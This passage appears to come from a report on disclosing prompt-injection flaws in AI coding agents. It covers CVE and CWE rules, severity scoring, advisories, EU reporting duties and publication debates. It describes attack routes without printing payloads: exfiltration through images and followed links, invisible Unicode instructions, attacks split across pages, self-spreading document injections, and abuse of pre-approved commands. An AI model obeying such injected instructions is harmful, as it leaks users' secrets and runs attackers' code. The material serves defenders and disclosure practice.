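Copilot automatically showed comments within files, and these raised security concerns about 27 patches. It hid only its low-confidence comments, which concerned 17 patches, until someone opened them. A maintainer could therefore have seen most of the warnings, but still had to judge whether each patch was malicious. The specialised filters did badly because they look for attempts to manipulate a model, and many of these reports read like complaints from an annoyed developer. The costs also favour the attacker. A false report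 cost about $0.0003 to write and about $0.003 to check with the best filter. Having SWE-agent write the patch cost $0.87, nearly 3,000 times as much as writing the report.

The experiment used a model from May 2025 and accepted every report without a person checking whether it made sense. Reviewers found the reports plausible at first, but thought a person who investigated would have stopped most of them. A project that uses such an agent should therefore have someone approve each report before the agent starts, and should never let the agent undo a security fix without asking. An honest reporter who thinks a security fix has broken something can help by explaining which protection should remain.

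Reporters and contributors should never put a live payload in a title, description or comment. Quotation marks, a code block or the words "do not run this" don't make it safe, because the model receives the payload in the same input as the rest of the text. Deleting it later doesn't help much, because the agent may have acted within seconds, GitHub may have emailed the text to followers, and public archives may have kept a copy, as happened with the deleted issue in Cline's repository.

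The same caution applies to commit messages, branch names and test files, which reviewing agents also read. The reporter should attach the exact attack text to the private report as a separate file, say what it is, and ask the maintainers to keep it away from their agents. In public, a description such as "an issue title can make the bot close other issues" is enough for a maintainer to understand the fix.

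## Advisories and vulnerability identifiers for flaws that involve a model

Most projects that installed the issue bot don't follow its list of merged changes, so they may not notice the repair. An advisory gives their maintainers a reason to update today and lets scanning tools find the affected version among a project's packages. It also prompts maintainers to look for damage that an update can't undo, such as a stolen key. Some developers instead release a silent fix, a repair that they don't identify as security-related.

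### The argument for silent fixes

Supporters of silent fixes argue that a notice helps only people who can act on it. If a company has repaired the software on its own servers, its customers have nothing to install, and a description of the flaw might help someone attack a similar product. Each notice also takes attention away from others. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security pointed out that only a small fraction of published flaws ever need urgent action.

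Publishing a flaw can help customers even when the case for silence is strong because the vendor has already fixed it on its own servers. In Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted coding agent, a stranger could write content that ran commands in a customer's workspace when the agent repeated it to the user. Amazon fixed the service and announced on November 25, 2026 that customers needed to do nothing, according to the record in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page maintained by Luxembourg's computer incident centre. But the flaw had been there from May 18 to October 30, so the announcement gave customers who kept access keys in their workspaces during those 165 days a reason to consider replacing them.

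The argument is much weaker for software that users install, because some of them run old versions. Google's action for running its Gemini agent normally fetches the latest release of Gemini CLI, the underlying program, so most workflows got an April 2026 fix automatically. Workflows set to use an older version stay on it. In the advisory, which appears in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), Google asked their owners to upgrade and review their settings. People with automatic updates needed the notice too, because the fix changed which folders the program trusts and could make some workflows fail silently.

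Anthropic also updates most copies of its coding agent, Claude Code, automatically. In its advisory on a 2026 flaw, according to GitLab's copy, it still tells people who update by hand to install the new version. After an earlier flaw, Anthropic forced old versions to update, according to GitLab. Few open-source maintainers can force updates on other people's installations. They also gain little from withholding an advisory, since the repaired code is public.

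### Who may assign a CVE identifier

The CVE Program authorises organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to assign identifiers for a stated range of products. Many of these authorities are suppliers, such as Google and GitLab, which assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. The identifier for the 2026 flaw in Claude Code, however, was assigned by GitHub.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, give the first opportunity to assign a CVE identifier to the authority whose scope fits best, usually the supplier. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, it has another 72 hours to have a different authority assign the identifier. If the flaw is still secret and the supplier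 denies that it is a vulnerability, the requester must use the programme's dispute procedure.

A reporter who has been refused an identifier therefore has a quicker route to one after publishing the flaw than before. That is a poor reason to publish early, since an identifier alone protects nobody. The deadlines may also slip. Daniel Larson of CISA told the July forum that queues were growing at the authorities that handle cases nobody else covers, and that overloaded suppliers may struggle to confirm findings in time.

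Several of the rules help with the disputes that prompt injection causes:

| Rule | Consequence for an LLM pipeline |
|---|---|
| An authority may not decide solely on the type of technology, such as AI or cloud services | "It's only the model" is not enough to refuse a number |
| An authority should assign a number whether or not a fix exists | An injection with no complete repair can qualify |
| Behaviour without a security impact should not count | A chatbot that talks like a pirate does not qualify |
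| Insecure default settings should count, but an authority may exempt well-documented, widely known ones | OpenClaw's habit of running commands without approval could go either way |
| Getting past an inherently imperfect filter should not count, unless the filter is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw | A new phrasing that beats a phrase filter is usually not a new vulnerability |
| An authority that can't decide should assign a number | Borderline cases tend to get one |

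An identifier doesn't mean that most vendors would accept the report. In November the security firm VulnCheck assigned one to a flaw that let logged-in users of REMS, a monitoring product, extract the system prompt, though Microsoft would not consider that a vulnerability.

Another rule determines whether a weakness shared by many products gets one number or several. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product, each gets its own number if that other product can be used securely. If it can't, a single number covers them all. A pipeline can use a model fairly safely by limiting what the model's output can trigger, as the repaired bot does, so the number should usually belong to the pipeline. NVIDIA argues for the same conclusion in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. A working group on AI likewise told the CVE Board, which governs the programme,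 that most issues arise in applications of models.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would like AI companies to assign vulnerability identifiers too. ENISA's disclosure expert, Johannes Kaspar Clos, named Anthropic as a potential numbering authority in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. This could speed up numbering, but a company that assigns identifiers is also the first to decide whether a flaw in its own agent counts as a vulnerability.

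### Why flaws in hosted services often get no number

An older CVE rule required that customers control the affected software or be able to install it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, criticised this rule as out of step with cloud services, and the current rules have dropped it. Providers still have a lot of discretion not to disclose flaws. An authority that assigns CVE numbers should publish a flaw and give it a number if the flaw could cause significant harm or if other people need to act. A provider that acts as the authority for its own services can decide that neither condition holds once it has repaired its servers. It is also not allowed to assign a number to a flaw that nobody intends to publish, so it can avoid assigning one by keeping the flaw secret.

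Google Cloud began assigning identifiers to critical flaws even when customers don't need to act, with a tag that marks the product as exclusively hosted, SecurityWeek reported. That policy would not cover a less serious injection, and other companies don't have to adopt it. In the Comment and Control case, all three companies paid for the reports, but none had published an identifier by the time the researcher went public.

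### What 295 advisories contain

Shifat and colleagues collected their 295 advisories by searching GitHub's database for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp" (a standard for connecting models to tools). The advisories concerned 133 software packages, which they sorted by reading the documentation. Of the advisories, 226 concerned packages built to run or direct language models, and 34 concerned packages that often support such software, such as databases. The other 35, about 12%, were false matches, concerning packages that had little to do with it.

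Besides code and command injection, the most frequent weakness was unsafe deserialization, with 22 occurrences. Deserialization turns stored data back into objects in a program, and data from an attacker can carry code that the program then runs.

The researchers chose the 100 advisories for hand labelling at random from those about the first two kinds of package. Two researchers labelled them independently, using a list of ten LLM risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Their agreement was good (a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they settled their differences by discussion.

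| Risk | Advisories, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain (weak or compromised models, tools and packages from others) | 44 |
| Excessive agency (a model with more freedom or permissions than is safe) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption (running up costs or exhausting a machine) | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
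| Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (numerical representations of text) | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because many advisories had several labels. Of the 18 advisories labeled prompt injection, ten were also labeled excessive agency and ten were also labeled improper output handling. Seven had all three labels, so 13 had at least one of the other two. In those 13, the maintainers had something to fix besides the model's susceptibility to prompt injection.

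Supply chain may rank first partly because the data come from GitHub's database, which mostly describes packages that other developers build on. The sample of 100 advisories is too small to reliably rank the next two categories, excessive agency and prompt injection. The 20% for excessive agency is well within the 95% Wilson interval for prompt injection, which runs from about 12% to 27%.

GitHub's advisories have fields for the package, the affected versions, the severity and the class of weakness, but none for whether a model is involved. Shifat and colleagues therefore had to read the documentation of 133 packages. For the same reason, users can only search by keyword and read the results to find out which of their packages have had flaws that text from a stranger could trigger.

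A sample selected by keywords can't establish how common prompt injection is in LLM pipelines. It misses advisories that don't contain the keywords and overrepresents projects that publish more of their flaws. The study also has no comparison group of software without a model, so it doesn't show whether adding a model makes a package less secure. The advisories concern software that people install, so services such as Kiro Web hardly appear in the sample.

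### When CWE-1427 fits

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a standard list of types of software weakness, maintained by the non-profit MITRE. It has included prompt injection since November 2024. MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. MITRE treats this as a kind of command injection.

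A record published in November 2026 describes a clear example of this class in veans, a companion tool for the task manager Vikunja that briefs a coding agent on a project. Veans copied project titles word for word into the part of the prompt that the agent treats as authoritative, so anyone who could edit a title could give the agent instructions.

MITRE advises that another class may fit better if the main problem is a secret in the prompt, a jailbreak, or a third-party source that the software should not have trusted. The last of these includes many indirect injections, which are often the dangerous ones. A practical test is to ask where the repair goes. The issue bot provides three examples:

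- If the bot pastes an issue's title into a shell command, the class is CWE-78, OS command injection.
- If the connector carries out whatever the model returns, CWE-1426 fits. MITRE defines it as failing to check properly that a generative model's output conforms to the intended policy.
- If the library mixes the stranger's text with the maintainers' instructions, the class is CWE-1427.

The repair described earlier restricts the connector, so the bot's advisory should list CWE-1426 first. It can reasonably list CWE-1427 as well, because the injection is still possible. Other maintainers also combine classes. In Eclipse Theia, a tool for building code editors, opening a malicious repository could replace the AI's instructions. GCVE's copy of the record lists both CWE-1427 and a class for including functionality from an untrusted source.

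MITRE rates cleaning user input as a highly effective defence. This works in its own example, where a program expects two CWE numbers and can reject anything else. The body of an issue can contain any sentence, so no such check exists for it.

Few advisories have been labeled with CWE-1427. Shifat and colleagues list every pairing of a risk and a weakness class that occurred at least four times in their sample. Prompt injection with CWE-1427 is not on the list, so at most three of the 18 prompt injection advisories had that label. CIRCL's page links 32 vulnerabilities to the class, but one of them, apparently included by clerical error, is a flaw in the IBM i operating system that involves a library call and no language model. Counting records by this class is therefore an unreliable way to measure how common prompt injection is.

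### Three records compared

GitLab reserved CVE-2024-3303 on April 4, 2024 and published it 315 days later. The CVE Program's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab's enterprise edition. GitLab listed three ranges of affected versions and the releases that fixed the flaw, and thanked the person who reported it through its bounty programme.

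Customers could tell from this whether to update, but those who couldn't update that week learned much less, because GitLab didn't name the feature, the model or any setting to switch off. Both links for further detail required permission to view. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds its own analysis to CVE records, listed the weakness type as "Insufficient Information" in *CVE-2024-3303 Detail* (2025), although GitLab had assigned CWE-1427.

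The flaw in Claude Code was in a list of websites that the agent could fetch from without asking the user. Anthropic had included all of huggingface.co, where anyone can publish models. According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), an attacker who got text into the agent's context could make it request files from the attacker's own repository. The site counts such requests as downloads, and the pattern of downloads could carry stolen data out. The fix narrowed a permission, which may be why the record classifies the flaw as an overly permissive list and omits CWE-1427.

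The CVE record for Gemini CLI describes less of the problem than Google's advisory does. The advisory, dated April 24, covers two flaws. When the program ran without a user present, it automatically trusted configuration files in the folder it was working on, even if a stranger had supplied them. In a mode that skips approvals, allowing one harmless shell command in effect allowed all of them, which an attacker could exploit through prompt injection. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), published two months later, describes only the attack through a configuration file, so someone who reads only the record would not learn that prompt injection was involved.

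| | GitLab | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2024-3303 | CVE-2026-54316 | CVE-2026-12537 |
| Published | February 13, 2025 | June 23, 2026 | June 24, 2026 |
| Weakness class | CWE-1427 | CWE-183, CWE-200, CWE-515 | CWE-20 |
| Model's part in the attack | "using prompt injection" | Untrusted content in the agent's context | Not mentioned |
| Models tested | None named | None named | None named |
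| Remedy | Upgrade | Upgrade | Upgrade and follow a guide to safe settings |
| Could attackers automate it, in CISA's view | No | No | Yes |

Participants in the July forum wanted CVE information to better show how an attacker can combine flaws. All three of these would benefit, since none describes the whole path from a stranger's text to the harm.

### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a few ratings into a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, when the harm stays within the vulnerable system, the score is the sum of an exploitability figure, based on how hard the attack is, and an impact figure, based on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, rounded up to one decimal place. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or above are Critical.

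GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-3303* (2025) shows that GitLab and the NVD disagreed about both halves of the severity score. GitLab considered the attack difficult and thought it could alter data as well as reveal it, which gives 1.2 for ease of attack and 5.2 for damage, or 6.4 in total. The NVD considered the attack easy and thought it could only reveal data, which gives 2.1 + 3.6 = 5.7, a similar total despite the disagreement on both halves. An analyst who agreed with the NVD on difficulty and GitLab on damage would get 7.3, or High, while one who agreed with GitLab on difficulty and the NVD on damage would get 4.8.

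The difficulty rating is hard to assign when an attack on a model works only some of the time. CVSS version 3.1 allows only two values, and the higher one means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Attackers can often try again, so when repetition takes little effort, it seems better to rate the attack as easy and state the success rate in words, even though an attack that seldom works seems to fit the higher value. The higher value is more defensible when each attempt needs a victim's click or is likely to alert somebody.

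The damage from prompt injection depends on which tools the model can use, and MITRE calls the consequences "entirely contextual". The table illustrates this with CVSS 3.1 scores for one sentence injected into the issue bot, assuming that the attacker needs no special rights and no help from a user. The damage ratings are judgements, and another analyst might rate the damage differently.

| What the bot can do | Damage | Score if the attack is easy | Score if it is difficult |
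|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a label | Minor, to integrity | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Close issues | Minor, to integrity and availability | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Change any file | Serious, to integrity | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Run commands on a machine that holds secrets | Serious, to all three | 9.8 | 8.1 |

When users choose a program's permissions, a single severity score for a flaw can't be accurate for every configuration. Maintainers can score the default configuration, state that the score applies to it, and add a second score for the most common alternative.

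Disagreements can be larger than GitLab's. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the Claude Code flaw at 6.0 under CVSS 4.0, the newer version, and at 9.1 under version 3. Most of the gap comes from two differences in the full ratings, which the security company Intruder publishes. The 9.1 rating is based on serious damage to integrity and no involvement by a user, while the 6.0 rating is based on no damage to integrity and a user who is at least running the agent. Using the 6.0 rating's two assumptions in the version 3.1 formula gives 6.5.

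The order is reversed for Gemini CLI. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists scores of 10.0 under CVSS version 4.0 and 7.8 under version 3, while Google's advisory gives 10.0 under version 3.1. A company that fixes Critical flaws within days and High ones within a month could apply either deadline to this flaw, depending on which database its scanner reads.

### What the advisory should add

An advisory's standard fields identify the package and the version. For a flaw that involves a model, users also need to know which models the tester tried, which settings and permissions made the harm possible, and what they can do until they update. The existing format can hold much of this. For example, Amazon's record for Kiro Web named five models and used dates in place of version numbers. The list of models began with "such as", so other models may also have been affected.

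An advisory for the issue bot might read as follows, with invented details:

> Title: A stranger's issue can make the labelling bot close other people's issues
>
> Affected: Version 1.4.2 and earlier. Version 1.4.3 fixes the flaw.
>
> Settings: The default configuration is vulnerable if the bot runs on issues from strangers.
>
> Model tested: example-model, version of October 15, 2026. The attack worked in 40 of 50 trials. With a later version it worked in 12 of 50. We have not tested other models. Changing the model is not a fix.
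>
> Permissions: The key that our guide recommended also lets the bot change files.
>
> What to do: Install 1.4.3 and replace the key with one that cannot change files. If you cannot update today, switch the bot off. A narrower key does not stop version 1.4.2 from closing issues.
>
> Past attacks: Check which issues the bot has closed and whether its key has changed any files.
>
> What remains: A stranger can still cause a wrong label.
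>
> Severity: 7.5 with the recommended key, 6.5 with a key that cannot change files (CVSS 3.1).
>
> Weakness: CWE-1426, CWE-1427

The advisory includes the line about changing the model because some users will try that first. If a later model resists the attack better, the maintainers can add the new figure. They should still leave the advisory up, because some users will continue to run the old version with the old model.

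Workarounds matter most when no fix exists. In Shifat and colleagues' breakdown by type of package, 59 of 296 entries (20%) had no fix when the researchers collected the data (one advisory was apparently counted twice). For users of those packages, the only protection an advisory could offer was switching off a tool or replacing a key.

### Reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

For some suppliers, telling others about a flaw is now a legal duty. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, and most of its other requirements follow in December 2027. Under the text as adopted, a manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product has to:

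1. send an early warning within 24 hours to ENISA and the responsible national response team, through a shared platform;
2. send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
3. send a final report within 14 days after a fix or another remedy becomes available.

Severe security incidents follow a similar schedule, with the final report due a month after the notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. That rules out a completely silent fix for a flaw that attackers are using, but not for one that a researcher reported first. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't require that a patch be possible, so a manufacturer would have trouble arguing that an exploited prompt injection falls outside it because all models have the problem.

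Under the Act, volunteers who publish open-source software without a commercial purpose are not manufacturers and have no duty to report. Foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use count as "stewards". They must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in the development, but are exempt from fines. A company that sells a product containing the volunteers' code is a manufacturer and has the full duties. Standalone web services mostly fall outside the Act, so it does little about silence about flaws in hosted products.

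The maintainers of the issue bot would have no duty to report if they gave it away as a hobby, but they probably would have one if they sold it. For anyone whose case falls between these two, it would be worth reading the current consolidated text, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, which could change how companies file them.

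## What to publish about a prompt-injection weakness

An advisory lists which version users should install and what they should switch off. The person who found the flaw often wants to publish a longer account, with the reasoning behind the attack, a video and perhaps the exact text that worked. Once developers have fixed an ordinary coding flaw, such an account mainly endangers people who haven't updated. An account of a prompt injection can also endanger users of other products, because text that manipulates one agent may manipulate another.

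### Four levels of detail

A public account can reveal that a weakness exists, how it works, which settings expose users, and the payload, meaning the exact text of the attack. For the issue bot, the levels would be:

| Level | For the issue bot | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A stranger can make the bot close other people's issues | A reason to update, switch the bot off or look for damage | The name of a vulnerable target |
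| Mechanism | The issue's text reaches the model, and the connector carries out any action the model outputs | Developers of similar bots can look for the same path | A plan they can adapt |
| Settings | The bot runs on strangers' issues with a key that can close them | Users can check whether they are exposed and change the setting | A way to search public workflow files for victims |
| Payload | The text of the test issue | A test for the repair | An attack that works without further effort |

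Defenders usually benefit most from knowing which settings expose an agent to attack, since they can do little with a general warning that agents are vulnerable. At the Black Hat 2026 security conference, researchers showed attacks on coding agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran in their own repositories. The three companies shipped similar default configurations, so other organisations could have the same exposure, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. A project owner who knows which default is vulnerable can check a workflow file for it in a minute.

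Researchers don't have to release the levels in this order. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) explains how attackers could get past human approval in three popular agents by adding harmful options to pre-approved commands. The security firm withheld the products' names because private disclosure was still under way. Developers of any agent could check their own list of approved commands, while attackers first had to work out which products were vulnerable, though that probably didn't delay them for long because there were only a few popular agents to try.

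Another firm, Aikido, published commands that it said could override a default restriction on who may start Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex in a workflow. CyberScoop reported that Aikido held back some of its evidence while it worked with other large companies.

The payload's value to an attacker depends on how much work went into it. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, attacked the coding agent Devin through web pages. In his conference slides, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), he notes that Devin often refused an attack contained in one page but consistently followed one split across two. Anyone who reads that can skip the experiments needed to discover it. But he also found that agents readily follow links, and that attacks often work on the first try once an agent has opened the attacker's page. In such cases, withholding the payload may delay an attacker by only the few minutes it takes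 to write another.

### When a payload outlives the fix

In March 2025 Rehberger told the developers of OpenHands, another coding agent, that text on a web page could make it download and run a hostile program. He had used the same text against an Anthropic agent in October 2024 and changed only the program to be downloaded for the OpenHands attack, according to Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*. Anthropic had closed the earlier report because the company's disclaimer already mentioned the risk. Leaving the text out of the OpenHands article would have achieved little, because he had already described it in an article about Anthropic's agent.

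A payload's wording may persuade many agents, but carrying out its instructions requires particular tools. Rehberger's *AgentHopper*, published on Embrace The Red, describes a demonstration virus that spreads through infected code. A single text contained separate instructions for GitHub Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro, each exploiting that product's own flaw. He published the project after all four vendors had patched those flaws, so the text might still have persuaded an agent but could no longer exploit them.

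A fix aimed at the wording gives much less protection. Every encoded variant that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried got past CAI's guardrails before the layered repair.

A weakness in a model can outlast many products. Gemini models can obey instructions written in invisible Unicode characters. Rehberger reported this to Google in February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*. The weakness affected Google's coding agent Jules in August 2025, and by December Rehberger was demonstrating it on Antigravity, a newer Google product. Researchers have a reason to publish the mechanism even if the model never changes, because developers who build on Gemini can protect their products by removing these characters before the text reaches the model.

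### Bargury's argument against private reports

Michael Bargury, who later reconstructed the attack on Cline, objects to the idea that responsible researchers should report every successful injection privately. His 2025 essay, mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, makes roughly this argument:

1. Developers can block one prompt, but another soon works, often on the same day.
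2. A vendor that calls the problem fixed therefore gives users and defenders a false sense of security.
3. The lasting risk comes from what the agent may do, because an attacker who takes it over can do the same. Vendors choose this balance between power and risk.
4. Customers can judge the balance, and the public can press vendors to be careful, only if they see what can go wrong.
5. Private reports keep those demonstrations from them.
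6. Researchers should therefore share successful injections publicly, as they share malware (hostile software).

Premise 1 still holds for filters that block phrases, but models have become harder to trick since it was written. Willison describes a 2026 challenge in which about 2,000 people emailed an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and none of their 6,000 attempts succeeded. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent models in Claude Code's auto mode, where software approves the agent's actions in place of the user. The upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about 0.5%, but this applies only to attacks like those in the test's 72 scenarios.

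Later that month, Rehberger got Claude Code in auto mode to run hostile code by having it unpack a malicious archive. He said the attack worked in 80% of attempts. A reader objected, and Willison agreed, that this wasn't prompt injection because the agent never obeyed instructions from the attacker's website, but the harm was the same. Replacing a blocked prompt may now take days of skilled work instead of an afternoon, but the weakness still isn't fixed.

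Premise 3 is true of only some agents. A vendor that lets an agent run any command has made a choice. But in August 2025 Rehberger showed that ChatGPT would load images from any address under a Microsoft domain where anyone can rent storage, and probably nobody intended that. Bargury acknowledges that vendors can make risky choices without realising it, and says private disclosure should be about an agent's architecture instead of a specific prompt.

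His own practice fits the distinction. In a later post on mbgsec, he describes attacks on several companies' agents and gives each vendor's response. For the attack on Salesforce's Einstein assistant, he notes that more than 90 days had passed and the ticket was closed.

The comparison with malware is a good argument for telling the public what a hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't show that the public needs the text of the prompt. Bargury says defenders share a malware sample's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A hash helps antivirus software recognise the file without giving anyone a copy. But changing one word of a prompt changes its hash, so sharing hashes of prompts would protect almost nobody, and sharing the prompts themselves would distribute the attack. Malware that defenders exchange is also usually in criminal use already, whereas a researcher's new prompt isn't.

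### Routes that vendors can close

The vendors' case for private reports rests on the point that the software around a model can often stop the harm even if the model stays easy to trick. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, estimates that around 95% of the time the real flaw is what an application lets the model do after an injection. Joseph Thacker, who earns bug bounties, gives three examples involving an assistant that reads email:

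| How the attacker gets the data | How developers can close the route |
|---|---|
| The assistant displays an image whose web address contains private data | Load images only from approved sites, or ask the user first |
| The assistant emails a summary to the attacker | Ask the user to approve outgoing messages |
| The assistant opens a web address that contains private data | Forbid web requests, or allow only addresses that the user supplied |

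All three attacks start with a hostile email, but each needs its own fix. Thacker complains that some companies treat such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection. He advises reporters to name the harm and the route in the title, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". A title like this also makes a better headline for a public account, since users can tell at once whether they use the feature.

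Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool, much as Thacker recommends, to addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. The researcher Ayush Paul found that the tool could also open links on pages it had already opened. He built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out private details by following the links. Willison reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow those links, which blocked this route however an attacker phrased the request. Publishing the flaw before that fix would have helped attackers, and users could not have fixed the tool themselves.

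Private reports can also reveal that a protection covers one tool but not another. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's GitHub action removed secrets from the environment in which Claude ran commands, but the file-reading tool could still reach them through a system file. Anthropic blocked access to such files in Claude Code version 2.1.128.

Thacker accepts that some products have no such route to close. If a model reads security logs and decides which events deserve an alert, an attacker can put text in the logs that makes the model ignore a real threat. A person could check every event, but then the model would be pointless. Microsoft Word may present a similar problem. Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in one document could make Copilot copy them into the next, so the attack spread by itself. According to Willison, Microsoft had 144 days before publication and had no mitigation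 for the whole class of attack.

In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) replies to Thacker that prompt injection is a vulnerability even when nobody can patch it. He compares it to the danger the Pope faces when he walks into a crowd. The Pope accepts that danger because of his role, but the people responsible for his safety should still count it as a vulnerability, and might think of another way to hold the event. Miessler worries that developers who call the weakness inherent will stop looking for better designs.

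The timing of publication should depend more on whether a delay would help than on how the weakness is labelled. A delay helps when the vendor can close the attack route and is working on it. If nothing can close the route, developers still need a short time to reduce permissions, but any further delay only postpones the warning. Bargury and the vendors could accept this rule and still disagree about particular cases, because vendors tend to see a removable feature as essential.

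### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published almost daily articles about flaws in AI agents, mostly coding agents. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) says that, for every coding agent he reviewed, he reported the flaws to the vendor before publishing. He meant the series to raise awareness and, according to Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), to hold unresponsive vendors accountable.

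Similar series about Apple's software and PHP had already drawn press coverage in early 2007, according to *Month of bugs*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. In a headline, ZDNet called one of them "controversial" but said it was getting results.

Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 articles: 27 cover 15 named products, one deals with research agents in general, and the last presents the demonstration virus. The table covers the nine products with a known reporting date. For products with several flaws, it shows one report.

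| Product | Reported in 2025 | Time until the article | State when the article appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | March 13 | 150 days | Acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Devin | April 6 | 122 days | Acknowledged, later questions unanswered |
| Google Jules | May 21 | 84 days | Not fully mitigated, as far as Rehberger could tell |
| Claude Code | May 26 | 77 days | Fixed on June 6 |
| Cline | May 29 | About 90 days | Not fixed |
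| Windsurf | May 30 | About 83 days | Not fixed |
| Manus | June 1 | About 85 days | Unclear |
| GitHub Copilot | June 29 | 44 days | Fixed the same day |
| Amazon Q Developer | July 5 | About 45 days | Fixed on July 17 |

Amp and Kiro had also fixed flaws before Rehberger wrote about them. That makes five products with fixes and six without a confirmed fix. More time did not produce more fixes. OpenHands and Devin had the most time and remained exposed, while Anthropic and Amazon needed 11 and 12 days. Warning developers before publication didn't always lead to a confirmed fix either. Rehberger told the developers of OpenHands on July 10 that he would publish in August, and he sent Manus a draft about a month ahead, according to Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*. Google asked to see drafts and received them the week before publication,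 but Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* says he had heard nothing about the status of the flaws by the time he published.

Publication did prompt some responses. The company behind Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, had acknowledged Rehberger's report within days and then stopped answering. Around the time the first article came out, the company contacted him to say it would work on fixes, but gave no date (Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*).

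Amazon had fixed its products before the articles came out, but had told Rehberger that it would not issue an advisory or CVE identifier for one of the flaws, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*. On October 7 it published a notice after all, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), which opens by citing the series and covers four articles, including the one about that flaw. The articles very likely prompted the notice, which came 82 days after the first fix became available to customers on July 17.

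In its notice, Amazon also qualifies the claims by saying that some attacks needed an open chat session and deliberate access to a malicious file, and that another needed a developer to accept a suggestion. A public account should include such conditions because they help users judge how worried to be. A researcher who shares a draft with the vendor can include them, or explain why they are easy to meet.

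Halfway through the series, Willison (2025) called it "fantastic and horrifying" in *The Summer of Johann*. He thought most of the unfixed flaws could not be fixed without making the tool much less useful, and described some products as "insecure as designed". *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper about the series, argues that the industry increasingly treats insecure designs as normal and leaves users responsible for the consequences.

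Vendors mostly objected to individual reports, but the format also has weaknesses. The one-month schedule suited some products better than others, and a security team that used several of the agents had a new problem to assess almost every day. The series also has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the vendors would have acted on a private report alone.

### Three teams and one editor

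Rehberger withheld the payloads and some technical details for Windsurf because nobody had fixed the flaws. But in his first article he explained that a hostile file could make the agent read secrets and send them out, through a tool that opens web pages without asking the user or through an image. He also told developers how to close both routes.

Others had reported the same weakness to Windsurf before Rehberger's article appeared. The security firm Tenable reported an attack through the page-reading tool on July 15, and HiddenLayer (2025) reported one that stole a secret from a project's files on August 1. HiddenLayer wrote again two weeks later, got no response, and published on October 17, including the text of a working attack. Tenable also published the steps of its attack while no fix existed.

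If Rehberger's article appeared around August 21, his redaction kept a ready-made attack from the public for at most about eight weeks. The redaction may still have been worthwhile, because readers didn't need the missing details to protect themselves. But three reports in just over two months suggest that keeping the flaw private did not stop competent people from finding it. A researcher who withholds a payload should assume that somebody else will soon write one, and should work on getting users to change their settings.

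### Whether publication leads to attacks

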